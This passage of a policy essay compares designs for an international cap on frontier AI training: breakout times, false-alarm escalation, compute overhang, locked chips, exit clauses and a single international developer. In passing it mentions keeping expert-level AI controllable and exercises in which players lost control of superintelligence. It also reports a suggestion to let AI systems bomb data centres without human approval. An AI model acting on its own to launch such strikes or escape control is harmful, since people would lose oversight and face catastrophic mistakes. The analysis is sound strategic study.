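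If the doubt persists, the other government may hedge by recalling researchers, ordering chips and clearing some data centres so that it could start a large training run in a week instead of a month. These steps may be legal, and they are sensible if the site really is part of a breakout. But to the accused government, which may know that the drug company is telling the truth, its rival seems to be preparing to race on a flimsy pretext. The hedge is less alarming if the treaty lists permitted precautions in advance and inspectors can monitor the cleared data centres to confirm that they are idle.

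The accused government then counter-hedges by clearing its own data centres. Because it now fears sabotage, it may also move chips to new locations and restrict inspectors. This is probably the worst step in the sequence, since it removes the information that could end the crisis. Mueller's suggestions for averting attacks include making the status quo more attractive to a rival by offering transparency or shared technology, which would be valuable here. The incident channel that the US and China agreed in September 2026 might help too, if the two sides have already settled what to say on it. A rule that inspectors stay during a dispute may matter more than either.

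The next step is an open breakout. One government breaks out because it believes its rival has done so or is about to. The other is ready and follows within days. Neither has much of a head start, so both still have nearly the whole breakout time in which to stop. They could declare what they have trained, freeze it and return to the cap. The main obstacle is that each would want the other to stop first. The obvious solution is for both to take each step at the same time, under inspection.

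The chance that the sequence runs this far depends on how often governments stop it. At the rate assumed earlier, false alarms would occur in about 11% of years. If governments halted the sequence half the time at each of the three steps before an open breakout, false alarms would restart the race in about 13% of decades. If they halted it only a fifth of the time at each step, false alarms would restart the race in 44% of decades. This calculation treats the steps as independent, which they probably are not, since a government frightened enough to hedge is also more likely to misread the reply.

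Once countries are openly breaking out, the compute overhang makes the race faster than the one the cap interrupted. Suppose a breakout took 12 months when the countries signed the cap, and each country's compute has doubled every year since. The next table compares Gan's assumption about the value of extra compute with the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much compute makes the final run-up five times faster.

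| Years under the cap | Compute, compared with the start | Breakout time by Gan's rule | Breakout time by the AI Futures Project's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1 | 2 times | 8.5 months | 7.4 months |
| 2 | 4 times | 6 months | 4.6 months |
| 3 | 8 times | 4.2 months | 2.8 months |
| 5 | 32 times | 2.1 months | 1.1 months |

Better algorithms would shorten these times further, even if researchers discovered them for permitted purposes. But three years of safety research might make the new race less dangerous than the old one would have been.

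The overhang also leaves less time to respond to a secret breakout. If detection and restarting took four months in total, then in year 2 a country could still restart before the defector finished. By year 3, it would restart only days before the defector finished under Gan's rule, and more than a month after under the AI Futures Project's.

Governments can do little about the overhang once the race has restarted, so they would have to limit it while the cap still holds. Aarne and Petrie suggest a ceiling on the total compute in each country's data centres, which inspectors could check by tracking chips from the factory. If compute stayed at its original level, the breakout would still take about 12 months in year 3, unless better algorithms shortened it. The ceiling would also leave fewer chips for permitted uses, including the medical research and business software that make a cap tolerable.

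Without such a ceiling, the last chance to stop the race in year 3 would come in its first few weeks. Sabotage would be most tempting then, because each government would believe its rival was about to win and would know where most of the rival's chips were. An attack that disabled half of them would lengthen Gan's 4.2 months to about six. The governments could use the extra weeks to negotiate, but one would have just attacked the other.

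## Longer breakout times, hardware locks and a single developer compared

How long governments have to stop a restarted race depends mostly on how far below the threshold the cap holds them. A cap far below the threshold gives more warning of a breakout than one just below it, but the other parties then take longer to match a breakout, and their threat to do so may no longer deter one.

In the table, as in the earlier examples, detecting a breakout takes three months and restarting takes one month. The weaker rival has a quarter of the defector's chips and, under Gan's assumption about the value of compute, works half as fast as the defector.

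| Breakout time | Time left when the rival restarts | Equal rival finishes | Weaker rival finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | None (the defector finished a month earlier) | 4 months later | 7 months later |
| 12 months | 8 months | 4 months later | 16 months later |
| 36 months | 32 months | 4 months later | 40 months later |

Against an equal rival, more distance adds time without any disadvantage. A weaker rival falls further behind, because the difference in speed has longer to add up. (The 40 months is probably too pessimistic, since the weaker country could buy more chips along the way.) Distance may also lengthen the restart delay if researchers find other jobs and companies stop maintaining the software for very large training runs. If restarting took nine months instead of one, an equal rival would finish a year behind the defector. It would still start its own programme two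 years before the defector finished, which would leave time for sanctions and negotiation. However, the threat of a three-year race may not worry a leader who expects to leave office in two years.

### Buying distance

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers is the best-known attempt to set a breakout time by agreement. Breakout time meant how long Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The negotiators wanted to raise it from two or three months to at least a year. Iran removed about two thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and got rid of 98% of its enriched uranium.

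The US left the deal in 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, and by 2024 American officials thought it could break out in a week or two. The longer breakout time made the collapse take years, though it did not save the deal. Nobody relied on matching a breakout, because five of the six powers already had nuclear weapons and would have responded with sanctions or force.

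A proposal from September 2026 would copy this design for AI. It would set the cap so that a skilled and well-funded team would still need two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities, meaning AI that can improve itself without human help or can help someone carry out a biological attack. One year would be enough for slow institutions to react, but forecasts of AI progress are so uncertain that aiming for one year might leave only four months.

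The proposal estimated that AI was then only one to two years from fully autonomous self-improvement, so freezing it at that level would leave too short a breakout time. Governments could push everyone's starting point back by deleting the strongest models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6, but no further than the best open-weight models, which people have already downloaded and which were six to eight months behind. Adding those months gives a breakout time of about 18 to 32 months. To stretch 18 months to three years, research would have to go half as fast, which by Gan's rule means removing three quarters of the chips.

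Deleting models also rewards cheating. A model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, fit on a few disks, and no inspector could prove that every copy had been deleted. Schelling had the same worry about hidden plutonium. Suppose deletion lengthens an honest country's breakout time from 12 months to 18, while its rival keeps a secret copy. If the rival breaks out, it finishes in month 12. The honest country restarts in month 4 and finishes in month 22, so the rival leads by ten months instead of four. Cutting the number of chips looks like a safer way to lengthen breakout times, because large numbers of chips are much harder to hide than files.

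Scher and colleagues would gain distance by controlling chips and research. Their draft treaty would stop development before AI can automate AI research, possibly for decades. They chose a low cap on training compute because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, but the cap provides little distance by itself. If the threshold were 10^27 operations, a country with a data centre like Colossus 2 could get there from the cap in about ten days. The country would still face inspectors in that data centre and, if the ban on research had worked, would not know how to make good use of the extra compute.

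If a country broke out anyway, the treaty's members would try to stop its project instead of matching it. They could impose sanctions and visa bans or disrupt the project. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk by Scher, also considers destroying infrastructure. These measures could work against a small country. If the defector were the US or China, only the other would be strong enough to act, and it would face the risks of escalation that make sabotage a doubtful deterrent. Being able to match the other's project would be a useful fallback for those two countries, but decades without frontier research would erode that ability.

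### Plan A and a pause near the threshold

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would stop much closer to the threshold. As Gan summarises it, the US and China would make a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group doubts that anyone can prevent superintelligence altogether and wants to slow it down until the world is ready.

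Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, explains the choice in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. AIs at the level of human experts are probably weak enough to control, and they would be strong enough to double the economy every year and do most of the research on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably want what people want. He doubts that a complete shutdown would last, but says he might support one if he became convinced that governments could make deals that held for decades.

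Another reason is that a complete halt gives hidden projects time to catch up, whereas declared projects that keep moving can stay ahead. Kokotajlo adds that if a small hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years, the declared ones could do it within months. By Gan's rule, a project with 100 times the compute would need about two and a half months. So anyone very worried about hidden projects should also worry about a cap that leaves huge declared data centres just below the threshold. The supporting document *Additional research for Plan A* reports that team members had different intuitions about hidden projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

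To make up for the short warning, Plan A would require companies to publish logs of their research clusters in real time. Rivals and outside scientists could then spot a violation almost at once, whereas a monthly audit would give a defector a month to work undetected. New chips would need regular codes from the rival country to keep running. The US would also build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, and China in one such as Canada, so that each could destroy the other's data centres without attacking its home territory.

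Forethought thinks that a delay of even a few days could be fatal, because a defector could copy out its new model before it lost the machines. One fix it suggests is to let AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but at the 1% monthly false-alarm rate assumed earlier, an automatic system would have about a 45% chance of wrongly destroying the data centres within five years.

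Carrying out the threat would also undo mutual latency. Under Plan A, the US would have 35% of the world's AI compute by 2040 and China would have 20%. After the destruction, they would hold 80% and 8% of the remaining reserves. By Gan's rule, Chinese research would then take 3.2 times as long as American research, up from 1.3 times. China would therefore damage its own chances in the race by punishing an American breakout, and the US has good reason to know this.

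Forethought would rather freeze hardware and let software improve slowly. If that cap failed, countries would have to build data centres before they could race at full speed. Kokotajlo thinks this is a reasonable alternative, but points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Better software would also leak to hidden projects more easily than chips would.

### How a cap ends

Most proposals treat a cap as temporary, so governments would be thinking about its end from the start. Finke looked at nuclear, biological, naval and environmental treaties and found none with criteria for when its limits have served their purpose. Most only have rules for members that want to withdraw.

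A fixed end date is easy to verify, but it weakens the threat that rivals will match a breakout. If a race will begin in month 60 anyway, a country that breaks out in month 58 gives up only two months of the cap when its rival responds. Developers could also spend the last months getting staff and data centres ready for the race.

Finke recommends a five-year limit on training compute. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, which would have to cover loss of control, catastrophic misuse and harm to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. A party could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest-built frontier data centre took about that long, so the members could stay ahead of an outsider that was catching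 up.

A four-month notice period may be too short for members who fear each other. In the earlier example, where compute doubles every year, the time needed for a breakout falls from 12 months to about two after five years. A member could announce its withdrawal, secretly begin the forbidden training that day and finish before the notice period ended. Finke also envisages raising the limit in steps, which looks safer because all parties move up together and can object at each step.

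Exit conditions based on safety are harder to check, and governments could manipulate them. Scher and colleagues would require a consensus that alignment methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a global development project that proceeds with caution. If the project needed a particular country as a member, that country could keep the cap in force by refusing to join. If the cap could be lifted only in the absence of AI accidents, anyone who wanted to keep it would have a reason to cause one.

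Plan A would let the pause continue indefinitely if nobody had solved alignment, but the compute overhang would grow with each extra year. The AI Futures Project has run about ten exercises in which players began with an informal agreement on something like Plan A. These went better on average than its other exercises, but in about two of them the players restricted compute so heavily that they did little alignment research. A new administration then abandoned the limits, raced to superintelligence and lost control of it. The players and organisers decided these outcomes, so they are weak evidence about what governments would do, but they illustrate how a cap can delay a race for years without making it safer.

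### Checking chips or locking them

Chips could enforce a cap by blocking forbidden computations. If they only report their activity, the agreement could suddenly collapse into the fast race that Aarne and Petrie warn about, though nobody would gain much of a lead.

Locked chips slow a country that openly leaves the agreement. It could not change the rules without the signatures of most or all of the other countries, so it would have to manufacture new chips without locks, which would give the others time to react. Aarne and Petrie note that no country has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips, which would slow the departing country further.

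A country's gain from secretly opening its own locks would depend on the method. If it had to tamper with each chip by hand, it would probably free only a few at a time, but by exploiting a flaw in the lock's software it might free a huge number at once. The country could then refuse to sign any change to the rules, and its rivals would remain bound by the existing ones.

In Aarne and Petrie's main example, if a country would have a 60% chance of winning by defecting from an agreement without locks, defecting is worth 0.81 times as much as staying, so the country stays. If cracking the locks raises that chance to 95%, defecting is worth 1.28 times as much as staying, so the country leaves.

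Locks therefore prevent most defections but make the remaining kind much more tempting. If each of two countries had a 2% chance a year of finding such a flaw, there would be about a one-in-three chance that at least one of them found it within ten years. Neither could be sure the other had not found one, and Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone could make locks unacceptable to major states.

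Better design would reduce the risk. For example, every operation could pass through two security processors, one from each bloc, and the chip would shut down if they disagreed, so a cheat would need to defeat both. The rules would probably have to be crude, because a chip cannot easily tell whether an arbitrary computation is dangerous. A lock that limits training compute is much more realistic, but it would limit capabilities less as algorithms improved.

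A lock that opens on public notice might combine the advantages of both kinds of agreement. Any party could request a release, every other party would learn of it immediately, and all the chips would unlock together a few months later. This would help enforce a notice period like Finke's, since a country could not start early on its locked chips. If one party had already cracked its locks, the others would need a way to open theirs immediately without that party's signature. A false accusation could then unlock all the chips, a problem that automatic restart clauses also have.

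### Handing the frontier to one developer

With a single developer, the other countries give up their frontier programmes and have to trust the one that remains. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues that such a project should have at least a temporary monopoly, so that it can slow down during the most dangerous period, and that even being able to pause for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. It also argues that the project should be set up so that no single country ends up controlling superintelligence.

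The country that hosts the project might seize it. Under the American plan of 1946, a country that seized an atomic plant would still have needed a year or more to make enough weapons to matter. There would be no such delay with an AI project that has crossed the threshold, because the host could seize a finished superintelligence. If the project was two years ahead of what the other members could build at home, they would need at least two years, plus the time to restart, to catch up to what the host had seized.

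Aarne and Petrie describe a helpful form of technology sharing, in which the project gives each member a copy of its model that runs on secure chips. The member could not extract or modify the model, and the project could not take it back. After a seizure, members would still have the same model to defend themselves with, although they could not use it as a base for training a better one. They could also keep their own chips and research teams on standby, so that mutual latency would insure them against the single developer. However, a member with enough capacity to match the host can also leave the project and race to build better AI.

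People inside the project are a danger too. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends detailed plans for internal power grabs, as well as military threats, rival projects and theft of the model. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that during a very fast intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI would determine what happened next and could choose whether to share power. *Should there be just one western AGI project* guesses, with great uncertainty, that merging the West's projects would be bad overall because it would concentrate power. International oversight might restrain a project better than one government would. But Finke points out that a successful global project could become powerful compared with any of its member states, which gives each state a reason not to create it.

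A single developer does better against hidden projects because it can keep advancing and stay ahead of them, but only if it keeps its secrets. If they leaked, its progress would help hidden projects advance, as the leader's progress helps the follower in Gan's main example. Countries outside the project would also have more reason to sabotage it as it neared the threshold, particularly if it belonged to one country.

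### Comparing the designs

The table covers the kind of defection that each design handles worst. It assumes that inspectors usually need about three months to find a secret breakout.

| Design and defection | Warning time | Head start | Incentive to strike | What the parties have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap far below the threshold, broken in secret | A year or more | About 4 months between equals, much longer over a weaker rival | Low at first, because other responses have time to work | That nobody has hidden models or algorithms |
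| Cap near the threshold, broken in secret | Days or weeks, or none if detection is slow | About 4 months, less with constant monitoring | High, because a short lead might be decisive | Very fast monitoring, and each other's willingness to respond |
| Locked chips, after one party cracks the lock | Possibly none | The detection delay plus the time others need to unlock | High once anyone suspects a crack | The design and manufacture of the lock |
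| Single developer, seized by its host | None if it has already crossed the threshold | Possibly years | High for countries that the host might threaten | The host and the people running the project |

A cap far below the threshold looks best on most of these tests, mainly because a government that notices a breakout late can still do something about it. It also gives up more useful AI than the other designs, so voters and companies might put more pressure on governments to abandon it. A cap nearer the threshold could be more popular and last a few years longer, but still be worse if it then collapsed into a two-week race.

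The order in which governments try these designs also matters. Forethought argues for freezing hardware first, because governments can allow more data centres later but would be very reluctant to destroy valuable ones. Distance from the threshold is likewise easier to reduce than to restore. A government can raise a low cap as safety research improves, but lowering a high one means deleting models and removing chips without being sure that nobody has kept a copy. A single developer would be at least as hard to undo. If its members dissolved it, the researchers would take home what they had learned, leaving every member much closer to the threshold than when the project began.
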